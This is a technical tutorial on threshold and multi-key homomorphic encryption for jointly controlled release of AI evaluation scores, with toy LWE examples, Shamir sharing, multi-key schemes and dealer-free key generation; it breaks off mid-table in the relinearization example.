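# Threshold and multi-key homomorphic encryption for joint control over released evaluation results

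## Why the decryption key is split, and how a split key works

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the secret key. The key holder then decrypts only the result. In threshold and multi-key HE, decryption requires several parties to cooperate. One application is the outside testing of AI models, where two organisations each have a secret and want to release a single number computed from both.

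Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 test questions and keeps them and their answers secret. A model owner keeps the model's weights secret (the learned numbers that determine what the model does). Both want to know how many questions the model gets right, and they have agreed to release this figure, say 731 out of 1,000, only if both consent. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) defines the model's accuracy as follows. Let M be the model's architecture, w its weights, x₁ to xₜ the questions and l₁ to lₜ the correct answers. Then zᵢ is 1 if M(w, xᵢ) matches lᵢ and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is (z₁ + … + zₜ)/t, here with t = 1,000. Neither side should learn more about the other's secret data than this fraction reveals.

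The model's owner and the test's owner both have good reasons for secrecy. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that stolen weights could be misused. A test loses its value once its questions get into training data, which can happen without bad intent. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey estimating that researchers leaked 4.7 million benchmark samples to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 just by testing the models.

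*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proves that if a task has infinitely many possible inputs, then for any finite test there is a model that answers every test item correctly and everything else wrongly. The model stores the right answers to the test and gives a wrong answer to any other input. Nobody would build that model, but its existence means that a perfect score proves very little by itself if the model's owner knew the test. Conversely, an evaluator who can inspect the model could write a test tailored to make it fail.

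Evaluations have usually required either the evaluator to hand over its prompts or the model's owner to hand over its weights, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Mostly the evaluator hands over its prompts. It queries the model through the owner's interface and has to trust the owner's promise to keep no logs.

### What goes wrong with one key

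Ordinary homomorphic encryption already solves part of this. It has one secret key, though, and somebody has to hold it.

Suppose the evaluator holds the decryption key. It encrypts its questions and answers and sends them to the owner, who runs the model on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted score. Asharov, Jain and colleagues describe the general form of this arrangement in *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (2012). Alice encrypts her input under her own key, Bob computes on it together with his own input, and Alice decrypts the result. The exchange takes two messages and protects the inputs quite well if both sides follow the rules, because the owner never sees the questions and the weights never leave the owner's machines. But the evaluator can read the score as soon as it arrives, and can publish or withhold it regardless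 of what the two agreed.

If the owner holds the key instead, the owner encrypts the weights, the evaluator runs the encrypted model on its own questions, and the owner decrypts the result. The owner learns the score first and can withhold a bad one. The evaluator cannot decrypt anything, so it has to trust the score the owner reports.

Having a cloud provider do the computing makes matters worse, because the weights and questions both go to it encrypted under the same key. The side that holds the key can decrypt the other side's inputs if it obtains the ciphertexts. A neutral key holder would protect the two sides from each other but could itself read everything.

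When the key is split, neither party alone can read the other's inputs or release the score, but either can block decryption by refusing to take part. Together, they can still decrypt anything encrypted under the joint key, including the questions and the weights, so each has to know what it is helping to decrypt.

### The hardware route to the same aim

The trials that have come closest to a real mutually secret evaluation used secure enclaves instead of homomorphic encryption. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory with keys that never leave the chip, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. An outsider can check that signature, a step called attestation, to confirm which program will handle its data before sending any.

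In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the set-up in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public language model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential tests. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and data, and AISI and Anthropic reviewed and signed it. An enclave on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud then loaded GPT-2 and the five rows, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

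Accounts differ on how long this took. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues report 28 minutes and 3 seconds for the whole process of drawing up, approving and running the computation, with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. It is unclear how to reconcile the two accounts. The job was tiny, just five rows on GPT-2, so we can infer little from either about how long a large evaluation would take.

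The trial also did not keep everything secret. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that, because the trial used public assets, it did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

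A pilot in 2026 did use real secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report running Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, again inside an H100 enclave. They are frank about the trust this takes:

- The cloud provider and the chip maker must not collude against the user.
- The chip maker must guard the secrets that it burns into each chip, and users have to accept its lowest-level firmware unseen, because the source is closed.
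- Everything else that runs inside the enclave must be free of leaks. In the pilot the evaluator could not inspect all of the code, since some of Google's proprietary code remained in it.
- Someone must verify the attestation. Google's own services signed and verified it.

That last item is awkward because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, so the evaluator was relying on the party it wanted protection from. A different host and an independent verifier would help. The 2024 trial relied on Nvidia's and Microsoft's attestation services, but according to its report, anyone could run such a service, provided the parties trust whoever does.

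Enclaves are popular because they slow computation very little. Rajore and colleagues timed Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, at 0.0530 seconds per sample on an ordinary H100 and 0.0535 seconds with the processor in confidential mode, a slowdown of about 1%. They also ran it under secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which the two sides exchange masked messages throughout the calculation. That took 12.3 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long, and generated about 199,000 gigabytes of traffic for 5,153 samples. Homomorphic encryption needs far less traffic than this but far more calculation.

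With the cryptographic approach, the secrecy of the inputs depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and on each side keeping its part of the key secret. Neither side has to rely on assurances from a chip maker or cloud provider.

### Encryption from learning with errors

The mathematical problem is learning with errors (LWE), which the cryptographer Oded Regev introduced. A stripped-down version with single whole numbers is enough to see how the encryption works. All arithmetic is modulo a number q, the ciphertext modulus, which means that numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach q, like hours on a clock. The secret key is a number s. To encrypt a message m, draw a random number a and a small random error e, and compute

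b = a·s + Δ·m + e mod q

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The fixed number Δ puts a gap between each possible message and the next. The error e is the ciphertext noise.

Anyone who knows s can recover m by computing b − a·s, which leaves Δ·m + e, then dividing by Δ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The rounding removes the noise if |e| is less than Δ/2. With q = 1024 and Δ = 64, m can take 16 values, 0 to 15, and |e| must stay below 32.

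The error is added on purpose to protect s. Without it, an attacker who knew the messages in a few ciphertexts would have ordinary linear equations for s and could solve them with school algebra. The errors make each equation slightly wrong, and combining the equations multiplies the errors until they hide the answer. In the real problem, a and s are long lists of numbers, and a·s is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The LWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell pairs of the form (a, a·s + e) from pairs of purely random numbers. As Asharov and colleagues recount, for suitable parameters this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If the assumption holds, a·s + e looks random and so hides the message it is added to.

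A public key is a set of such pairs that encrypt zero. To encrypt a message, a party adds up a random selection of the pairs and adds its message to the sum, without learning s.

Adding the a's together and the b's together for two ciphertexts of this form adds their messages and their noise. For example, if one ciphertext has message 3 and noise 5, and another under the same key has message 4 and noise 3, their sum has message 7 and noise 8, well below the limit of 32.

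Multiplication is much harsher. The product of the two decrypted expressions, divided by Δ to bring it back to scale, is

(Δ·m₁ + e₁)(Δ·m₂ + e₂)/Δ = Δ·m₁m₂ + m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + e₁e₂/Δ

Multiplying two ciphertexts also multiplies each one's error by the other's message. For the same two ciphertexts, the new message is 12 and the noise is 3·3 + 4·5 plus a fraction, or about 29. One multiplication uses nearly the whole noise allowance, and real schemes add some further error that this simple formula omits. The product also contains a term in s², and the computing party needs public keys called evaluation keys to turn the product back into an ordinary ciphertext under s.

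If the noise passes Δ/2, decryption rounds to the wrong message without producing an error. The parameters therefore limit the number of successive multiplications, which *HECO* (2022), a paper on a compiler for homomorphic encryption, calls the multiplicative depth. A larger modulus leaves more room for noise but makes every operation slower. The alternative is bootstrapping, a computationally intensive procedure that turns a noisy ciphertext into a less noisy one with the same message. A scheme that can compute any function in this way is fully homomorphic (FHE).

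Four schemes dominate, and all of them rest on LWE or on its polynomial version, ring-LWE:

- BFV computes exactly on integers and keeps the message in the high digits, as in the formula above.
- BGV also computes exactly on integers, but keeps the message in the low digits and the noise above it.
- CKKS computes on approximate real numbers and treats the noise as one more rounding error.
- TFHE works on bits and small integers, and its bootstrapping can apply a lookup table to the message while it reduces the noise.

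*The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) recommends BFV for voting and finance, where the decrypted value has to be exactly right, and CKKS for data analysis and machine learning, where tiny errors do no harm. An evaluation has a foot in each camp, since the model computes with real numbers and the score is a count. (Asharov and colleagues use the letters TFHE for threshold FHE in general, which has nothing to do with the scheme of that name.)

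### A joint decryption by hand

Decryption uses the secret s only in the product a·s. If s = s₁ + s₂, then a·s = a·s₁ + a·s₂, so two people can each compute one of the products. Asharov and colleagues built their threshold scheme on this observation. Each party is a key holder, and its part of the key is its key share. The encryption key that corresponds to s is the joint public key, and the parties can produce it without anyone combining the shares.

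This example again uses q = 1024 and Δ = 64, but shortens the test to 15 questions, of which the model gets 11 right. The owner's share is 5 and the evaluator's is −3, so the full key is their sum, s = 2, which neither of them knows. The score ciphertext, which holds the result before release, has a = 301 and noise e = 3.

| Step | Calculation (mod 1024) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of the score ciphertext, b | 301·2 + 64·11 + 3 | 285 |
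| Owner's partial decryption | 301·5 | 481 |
| Evaluator's partial decryption | 301·(−3) | 121 |
| Sum of the partial decryptions | 481 + 121 | 602 |
| b minus the sum | 285 − 602 | 707 |
| Division by Δ | 707/64 ≈ 11.05 | 11 |

The owner cannot reliably recover the score alone. If it subtracts its own 481 from 285, it gets 828 after wrapping round, and 828/64 rounds to 13. That score is wrong, but the owner cannot tell. If the evaluator's share were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1023, every score from 0 to 15 would fit what the owner sees equally well. Real shares usually have small entries, so keeping the score hidden depends on the hardness of LWE.

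The table also shows a serious leak. The evaluator knows a = 301 and receives 481 from the owner. Since 301·677 leaves remainder 1 modulo 1024, multiplying by 677 undoes the multiplication by 301, and 481·677 leaves remainder 5. The evaluator now has the owner's share, and with it the full key. Using numbers as large as those in real systems would not prevent this, because dividing by a known quantity is easy at any size. Key holders therefore add large random noise to each partial decryption before sending it, which is called noise flooding or smudging.

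Cryptographers distinguish two levels of protection against cheating. A protocol has passive security if it withstands parties that follow it but try to learn more than they should from the messages they see (semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, parties). It has active security if it also withstands parties that deviate from it (malicious parties). The toy example has no defence against deviation. If the owner sends 417 where it should send 481, exactly Δ less, the sum falls to 538, the subtraction gives 771, and 771/64 rounds to 12. The owner has awarded itself an extra correct answer, and the evaluator sees nothing odd in the arithmetic. Asharov and colleagues achieve active security by having each party attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that it computed its messages correctly and reveal nothing else.

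The toy scheme is insecure even with noise added, because it has only 1,024 possible keys and a laptop can try them all in an instant. In practice, BFV, BGV and CKKS use polynomials with thousands of coefficients for a, b and s, and q is often hundreds of bits long. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) gives a decryption equation for BFV that differs from the earlier one only in a sign: one half of the ciphertext, combined with the other half times the key, equals Δ·m + e. Because one polynomial can carry thousands of separate values, a single ciphertext can hold the right-or-wrong marks for all 1,000 questions.

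From start to finish, a release goes through these stages:

1. The parties decide who holds a key share and how many key holders must agree.
2. The key holders generate the joint public key and the evaluation keys, and each keeps its own share secret.
3. The computing party calculates the score on encrypted data and produces the score ciphertext.
4. The key holders check that this ciphertext holds the agreed score and nothing else, and approve its release.
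5. Each approving key holder computes its partial decryption, adds noise and sends it to the recipient, who combines the partial decryptions and reads the score.

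## Deciding who must agree: two-party, threshold and multi-key schemes

Before anyone generates a key, the parties must decide which groups of key holders will be able to decrypt. Cryptographers call this list of groups the access structure. The joint key can decrypt inputs as well as scores, so each side should consider whether it would let every group on the list read its secrets.

### Requiring both sides

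The simplest access structure contains one group, made up of the model owner and the evaluator. This is a 2-of-2 scheme, and additive sharing is enough for it, as in the earlier example with 5 and −3.

The drawback of requiring every party to decrypt is that one missing party makes decryption fail. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* lists three ways this can happen. A party may lose interest because the result isn't worth the effort of taking part. Its device may lose power or its network connection. An attacker can also stop the decryption by disabling just one party.

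If either share is permanently lost, nobody can decrypt anything encrypted under that joint key. This is less serious for an evaluation than for an archive, because the evaluator still has its questions and the owner still has its weights. They can generate a new key and repeat the computation.

Refusal is harder to deal with. An owner that expects a bad score can claim to have lost its share, and the evaluator cannot prove otherwise. Any access structure that prevents this also removes the owner's veto, because the veto is the power to refuse. The two sides can write a penalty for refusing into their contract, or agree in advance that the evaluator may announce that a score exists and that the owner blocked its release.

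### Letting any t of n holders decrypt

If the parties want to be able to decrypt even when a share is missing, they can use a t-of-n threshold scheme. These schemes usually rely on Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing method, which for a threshold of two uses the fact that two points determine a line.

The key is again s = 2, but there are now three key holders, any two of whom should be able to decrypt. The arithmetic is now modulo 1021, a prime close to the earlier 1024, because the method needs division by 2, which is impossible modulo 1024. If the randomly drawn slope is 417, the line is f(x) = 2 + 417x, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Holder 1 gets f(1) = 419, holder 2 gets f(2) = 836, and holder 3 gets f(3) = 1253, which is 232 modulo 1021.

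One share reveals nothing about the key. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 419 at x = 1, but for each of the 1,021 possible keys there is exactly one line that does so. Two holders can work out where their line crosses x = 0 by multiplying each share by a fixed number and adding the results:

| Holders | Multipliers | Calculation (mod 1021) | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and −1 | 2·419 − 836 | 2 |
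| 1 and 3 | 3/2 and −1/2, or 512 and 510 | 512·419 + 510·232 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and −2 | 3·836 − 2·232 | 2 |

The fractions turn into whole numbers because 2·511 leaves remainder 1 modulo 1021, so 511 plays the part of 1/2.

The multipliers are called Lagrange coefficients. For a threshold of t, the line becomes a random polynomial of degree t − 1, and the holder at point xᵢ uses

λᵢ = the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over all the other participating holders j

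The coefficients depend on who takes part. Holder 1 has coefficient 2 when it works with holder 2, and 3/2 when it works with holder 3. As in the additive case, the holders never need to assemble the key. Each can multiply the ciphertext by its share, and whoever combines the partial decryptions applies the coefficients.

A t-of-n scheme protects its secrets against up to t − 1 colluding holders and still works when up to n − t holders are absent. These two limits add up to n − 1, so for a fixed n, a scheme that tolerates one more absence tolerates one fewer colluder.

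### Why a neutral third holder removes the veto

It seems sensible to give a third share to a neutral body, such as an auditor, and let any two of the three holders decrypt. If the owner or the evaluator loses its share, the other can still decrypt with the auditor's help.

But the auditor can also step in when nobody has lost a key share. The evaluator and the auditor together meet the threshold of two, so they can release the score over the owner's objection. They can also decrypt the owner's weights if these are encrypted under the joint key, and the owner and the auditor can likewise decrypt the test questions. Each side could previously block decryption on its own, but now relies on the auditor's promise not to misuse its share.

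In a t-of-n scheme, a holder has a veto only if t = n. If t is smaller, at least t others remain when any one holder refuses, so they can proceed without that holder. A 3-of-3 scheme with the auditor would keep both vetoes, but it would also give the auditor one and add a third share that could be lost.

A 2-of-3 scheme is the right choice if the parties want an arbiter who can overrule either of them, for instance because a regulator requires the score to be released. It is unsuitable if both parties must approve the release.

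### Splitting each side's share among its own custodians

The two sides can have both vetoes and protection against loss if they share the key in two layers. They first split the key additively between them. Each side then divides its share among custodians it chooses.

In the running example, the owner's share is 5. The owner draws a random slope of 250 and gives its three custodians the values of 5 + 250x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 255, 505 and 755. Any two custodians can recover the 5. For example, the first two can compute 2·255 − 505 = 5. The evaluator splits its share, −3, in the same way. A release now requires two custodians from each side, and each side can lose one custodian without harm. Even together, the owner's three custodians know only the owner's share, so they cannot decrypt without the evaluator.

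A flat 4-of-6 scheme among the same six people would not do this. The owner's three custodians would need only one of the evaluator's to reach four, so a single disloyal employee of the evaluator could give the owner the test.

Each organisation can set up the second layer without the other's cooperation or a trusted outsider, because it knows its own share and can divide it itself. The custodians do not all have to be employees. For example, the owner could deposit one of its three shares with a law firm, which could help if one of the owner's own custodians lost a share but could do nothing alone.

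The same method works for any rule made of "and" and "or". Each "and" splits the secret additively between its branches, and each "or" gives both branches a copy. No rule of this kind can take into account why a side refuses, so a group that can overrule a side that merely dislikes the score can also overrule one that has good grounds to refuse.

### Why Lagrange coefficients spoil the decryption

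Additive sharing works well with lattice-based encryption because the noises that key holders add to their partial decryptions only add up when the combiner sums them. Noise is a bigger problem in Shamir sharing because the combiner multiplies each partial decryption, including its noise, by a Lagrange coefficient.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 decrypt a score of 11 out of 15, with a gap of Δ = 63 between neighbouring scores and ciphertext noise of 3. The total noise has to stay below about 31. If holder 1 adds a noise of 1, multiplying by its coefficient turns this into 512. The combiner then gets 63·11 + 3 − 512 = 184, and 184/63 rounds to 3 instead of 11.

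Holders 1 and 2 would have avoided this damage because their coefficients, 2 and −1, are whole numbers. Fractions cause it because, modulo a large number, 1/2 becomes about half the modulus, so the coefficient grows in proportion to the modulus.

Boneh and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2018, both of which *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* reviews. One is to make the noise divisible by the coefficients' denominators. For example, if holder 1 adds only even noise, the coefficient 3/2 turns a noise of 2 into 3, which is harmless. For n holders, multiplying all noise by (n!)² is enough, where n! is the product 1·2·…·n. The noise then grows by a factor of up to (n!)³, so the ciphertext modulus must be larger. For three holders the factor is 216, which adds about 8 bits to the modulus. Ten holders add about 65 bits, and a hundred add nearly 1,600, far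 more than a practical scheme can accommodate.

Their other remedy is to avoid fractions by sharing the key so that the holders only add pieces. For 2-of-3, the key is split into three additive pieces and each holder gets two, lacking a different one, so any two holders have all three. The number of pieces grows quickly with group size, however. In the simplest version, called replicated sharing, each holder stores as many pieces as there are ways to choose t − 1 items from n − 1, which is 2 pieces for 2-of-3, 126 for 5-of-10 and 92,378 for 10-of-20. The 2018 construction does better for large groups, but its shares still grow roughly as n to the power 4.2.

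Both remedies are therefore expensive for large groups and cheap for very small ones. A release with three custodians a side could use either.

### Applying the coefficient before the noise

In *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux (2022) gave a much more efficient method for holders who know in advance which of them will take part. Each holder first works out its own coefficient and multiplies its share by it. Modulo 1021, holders 1 and 3 get 512·419 = 118 and 510·232 = 905. These are additive shares of 2, because 118 + 905 = 1023, which is 2 modulo 1021. Each holder then computes its partial decryption with the new share and adds the noise afterwards, so the coefficient doesn't multiply the noise.

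To set this up, every holder starts with an additive share, divides it among all the others by Shamir's method, and adds up the pieces it receives. This adds one round of messages to setup and requires no trusted dealer, and each holder stores one share of constant size. In a benchmark with 20 holders and a threshold of 7, a holder's part of a decryption took 12.0 milliseconds, including 0.4 milliseconds to convert the share.

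This approach works only if everyone on the list of participants takes part. If holder 3 drops out after holder 1 has converted its share for the pair, holder 1's work is useless, and the remaining holders have to start again with a new list. Before they retry, they have to refresh the ciphertext by adding a new encryption of zero, because two noisy partial decryptions of the same ciphertext reveal more than one does. Helium, a later system, automates these retries. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* objects that an attacker could watch for the list and disable one listed holder each time, so that no attempt succeeds.

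*Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) does away with the list by encrypting the partial decryptions themselves. It works in two rounds:

1. Each holder encrypts its partial decryption and its noise separately, under two temporary keys. It sends both ciphertexts to the combiner and divides the temporary keys among all holders by Shamir's method.
2. The combiner sees who has answered and works out the coefficients. It multiplies only the encrypted partial decryptions by them and adds the encrypted noise as it is. Any t holders, who need not be the same ones as before, then help it to recover the one combined key that opens the total.

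Because the noise is sent separately, the coefficients do not multiply it. They do multiply the small errors in the temporary ciphertexts, but a somewhat larger modulus for these ciphertexts makes room for the larger errors. In laptop tests with 1,000 holders, the method ran 3.83 to 15.4 times as fast as an earlier two-round scheme in which the holders coordinate their noise. With few holders, the two took about the same time. The method has only passive security. Other protocols also support holders who answer at different times.

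For a two-party release, the list of participants is rarely a problem, because both organisations have to take part anyway and four custodians can agree on a time by telephone. An even simpler option is for two of the owner's custodians to recombine the owner's share on one of the owner's machines, compute the partial decryption there, add the noise and delete the share. The recombination coefficients do not amplify the noise because it is added last. One machine briefly holds the owner's whole share, but that share belongs to the owner and cannot decrypt anything alone.

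### Multi-key schemes

All the schemes described so far have one joint key, which the key holders must generate together before anyone can encrypt. In 2012 López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan proposed an alternative, the multi-key scheme. Each party generates its keys alone and encrypts its data under them. A computing party can still combine the ciphertexts, and decrypting the result requires the keys of everyone whose data went into it.

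*Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2019) describes multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS. The toy scheme can show how they combine ciphertexts. The modulus is again 1024, with Δ = 64. The owner's key is 5 and the evaluator's is −3, but these are now independent keys that nobody adds together.

The owner encrypts the number 4 with a = 301 and noise 2, which gives b = 739. The evaluator encrypts 7 with a = 210 and noise 1, which gives b = 843. The computing party writes each ciphertext with one place for b and one for each key, and fills the empty place with a zero:

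| | b | Owner's part | Evaluator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's ciphertext of 4 | 739 | 301 | 0 |
| Evaluator's ciphertext of 7 | 843 | 0 | 210 |
| Sum (mod 1024) | 558 | 301 | 210 |

To decrypt the sum, the owner computes 301·5 and the evaluator computes 210·(−3). In practice, each adds noise to their result. Subtracting both from 558 leaves 707, and 707/64 rounds to 11, which is 4 + 7.

A ciphertext under k keys thus has k + 1 parts, while a threshold ciphertext has two regardless of the number of holders. Ciphertexts in early multi-key schemes grew faster, with the square of the number of keys, according to the survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020). The 2012 scheme also limited the number of keys. One of its successors removed the limit but could not add further keys to a ciphertext after computing on it. Several early schemes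 could encrypt only one bit per ciphertext.

Separate keys make multiplication difficult. If the owner's key is s₁ and the evaluator's is s₂, the product of two combined ciphertexts contains terms in s₁², s₂² and s₁·s₂, and each term needs its own evaluation key. The owner can supply one for s₁² and the evaluator one for s₂², but neither knows s₁·s₂.

Chen and colleagues get round this with a public random value a that everybody uses. Leaving out the small errors, the evaluator's public key is p = −s₂·a. The owner picks another secret number r and publishes d = r·a + s₁, together with an encryption of r under its own key. Then

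s₂·d + r·p = r·a·s₂ + s₁·s₂ − r·s₂·a = s₁·s₂

The computing party knows d and p and has r in encrypted form, so it can assemble an encryption of s₁·s₂ without learning either key. The unwanted terms cancel only if both sides used the same a. Multi-key schemes therefore need some common setup, in which all parties use the same random values, ciphertext modulus and polynomial size. All of this is public, and the parties don't have to be online at the same time.

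Every pair of keys has its own product term, so the cost of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of keys. Rotating the contents of a ciphertext, the other common operation, only grows in proportion to it. Chen and colleagues measured both on a single thread of a laptop, with polynomials of 16,384 coefficients and a 438-bit modulus:

| Keys | Parts per ciphertext | BFV multiplication | CKKS multiplication | CKKS rotation |
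|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 110 ms | 59 ms | 24 ms |
| 2 | 3 | 257 ms | 165 ms | 49 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 717 ms | 521 ms | 95 ms |
| 8 | 9 | 2,350 ms | 1,845 ms | 193 ms |

These timings are from 2019, for a proof of concept built on Microsoft's SEAL library, and the paper includes the one-key row only as a reference point. The ratios are more useful than the absolute times. A CKKS multiplication took 2.8 times as long with two keys as with one. A threshold scheme avoids this slowdown because the computing party uses the joint key as it would an ordinary one.

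The 2019 experiment is close in form to a secret evaluation. A data owner encrypted an image of a handwritten digit from the public MNIST collection under its own key, and a model provider encrypted a small neural network under a different key. A server ran the encrypted network on the encrypted image in about 1.8 seconds, and the two key holders decrypted the answer together. The encrypted image took up 1.75 megabytes and the encrypted network 18.5 megabytes. The network classified about 98.4% of the test images correctly, the same as without encryption. However, it had only about 55,000 weights, while Llama2-7B is more than 100,000 times as large.

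Separate keys alone do not keep the weights safe. Sperling and Kulkarni point out in *SONNI* (2025) that a dishonest server can return the encrypted weights in place of the answer, and the model provider will help decrypt them without noticing. A joint key has the same weakness.

### Which scheme suits which release

With two parties, threshold and multi-key schemes give much the same protection, since nobody can read one side's input without that side's help. With more parties, any t holders of key shares in a t-of-n scheme can decrypt everyone's inputs, including those of a party that objects, whereas in a multi-key scheme nobody can decrypt a party's input unless that party takes part.

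Multi-key encryption is also convenient when the parties do not all know each other in advance. An evaluator could encrypt its test once, under its own key, and use it with one model owner after another. With a joint key, it would have to generate a new key and encrypt the test again for each owner. Adding owners would not slow down the computation of each score, because the running time depends only on the keys involved in that score, of which there are always two.

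The flexibility of a multi-key scheme is of little use to one owner and one evaluator who have already agreed to work together, and it would add computation to every multiplication. A 2-of-2 scheme with custodians on each side suits them better. Custodians are useful in a multi-key scheme too, because losing a key makes a score unrecoverable, just as losing a share does in a 2-of-2 scheme.

| | 2-of-2 | t-of-n, with t below n | Multi-key |
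|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The two sides generate a joint key together | The holders generate a joint key together and exchange Shamir shares | Each party generates its own keys; all use the same public random values and parameters |
| Who can open an input | Both sides together | Any t holders, even if the party that supplied it objects | The party that supplied it |
| Who can open a score | Both sides together | Any t holders | All parties whose data went into it |
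| Parties joining late | Anyone can encrypt under the joint public key, but a new key holder needs a new key or a new division of the old one | The same as for 2-of-2 | A new party generates its keys and joins; existing ciphertexts stay usable |
| Ciphertext size | Two parts | Two parts, but with a larger modulus in one of the 2018 schemes | One part more than the number of keys |
| Library support | OpenFHE and Lattigo, both open source | Lattigo includes the scheme of Mouchet and colleagues | The 2019 scheme was a proof of concept on SEAL |

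## Generating the joint key without a trusted dealer

In the earlier examples, the owner already had the share 5 and the evaluator the share −3. The easiest way to produce such shares is for a third party, called a trusted dealer, to pick a key, split it and send each side its share. But the dealer then knows the whole key and can decrypt the weights, the questions and every score for as long as anyone keeps the ciphertexts. Even if the dealer promises to delete the key, nobody can verify that it kept no copy. The dealer's program could run inside a secure enclave that shuts down afterwards, but the two sides would then depend on the chip maker again.

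The two sides can avoid relying on a trusted dealer by generating the joint key themselves. Each side sends one message to create the encryption key, and the evaluation keys take a little more work.

### Adding two key parts

In BFV and CKKS, a public key is a pair of polynomials (a, b), where a is random and b = a·s + e. The secret s and the noise e have small coefficients. Two such keys with the same a add up to another valid key, as Asharov and colleagues observed. A year before the t-of-n method described above, Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021), in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*, adapted this to BFV:

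1. The owner and the evaluator agree on a public random polynomial a.
2. Each side picks its own share sᵢ, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, and some small noise eᵢ. It keeps both secret.
3. Each side publishes its key part, bᵢ = a·sᵢ + eᵢ.
4. Anyone can add the parts: b₁ + b₂ = a·(s₁ + s₂) + (e₁ + e₂).

The result is a public key for s = s₁ + s₂, which neither side knows. For example, take a = 389, with q = 1024 as before. The owner picks noise 2 and publishes 389·5 + 2, or 923 modulo 1024. The evaluator picks noise 1 and publishes 389·(−3) + 1, or 882. The parts add up to 781 modulo 1024, which is 389·2 + 3, a valid public key for s = 2 with noise 3.

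The noise of the two parts adds up as well, and some of it ends up in every ciphertext. To encrypt a message m, a party picks small random polynomials u, f and g and computes u·a + f for the first half of the ciphertext and u·b + g + Δ·m for the second. Decryption subtracts s times the first half from the second, which leaves

Δ·m + u·e + g − s·f

Here e and s are both sums over all parties, so in the worst case the noise of a fresh ciphertext grows in proportion to the number of parties. With two parties it at most doubles, which uses one bit of the ciphertext modulus. Mouchet and colleagues do not consider this growth a concern even for large groups.

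Under the LWE assumption the parts look random, so the sides can exchange them unencrypted. But they need to authenticate each other's messages, because an outsider who controls the connection could otherwise replace the evaluator's part with its own.

### Encrypting the square of an unknown key

The evaluation key that removes the s² term after a multiplication is called the relinearization key, and it is essentially an encryption of s² under s. (That publishing this is safe is an extra assumption, which ordinary BFV makes too.) As with multi-key schemes, the difficulty is the product of the two secrets:

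s² = (s₁ + s₂)² = s₁² + 2·s₁·s₂ + s₂²

Here the middle term is −30, and neither side can compute it alone.

Asharov and colleagues solve this in two rounds. In the first, each side encrypts its own secret under its own key, and the other side encrypts a zero using the same random a. The two ciphertexts add up to an encryption of the first side's secret under the joint key. After this round there are encryptions of s₁ and s₂ under the joint key. In the second round, each side multiplies both of them by its own secret, which gives encryptions of all four products, and these add up to s². To hide the number it multiplied by, each side also adds an encryption of zero under the joint public key and some large extra noise. (Their scheme uses a new key for each level of multiplication, which I leave out here.)

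Mouchet and colleagues also use two rounds but add less noise, because they do without the encryptions under the joint public key. Each side picks a second small secret uᵢ as a mask, and the masks cancel at the end. With the signs used here and the noise left out, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Each side publishes uᵢ·a + sᵢ and sᵢ·a. The sums over both sides are h₀ = u·a + s and h₁ = s·a.
2. Each side publishes sᵢ·h₀ and (sᵢ − uᵢ)·h₁. These add up to (s·u·a + s²) + (s·h₁ − u·s·a), which is s·h₁ + s².

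Together with h₁, this last sum is an encryption of s² under s. Here are the numbers for a = 389, with masks of 1 for the owner and 2 for the evaluator:

| Message (mod 1024) | Owner | Evaluator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: uᵢ·a + sᵢ | 394 | 775 | 145 |
| Round 1: sᵢ·a | 921 | 881 | 778 |
| Round 2: sᵢ·145 | 725 | 589 | 290 |
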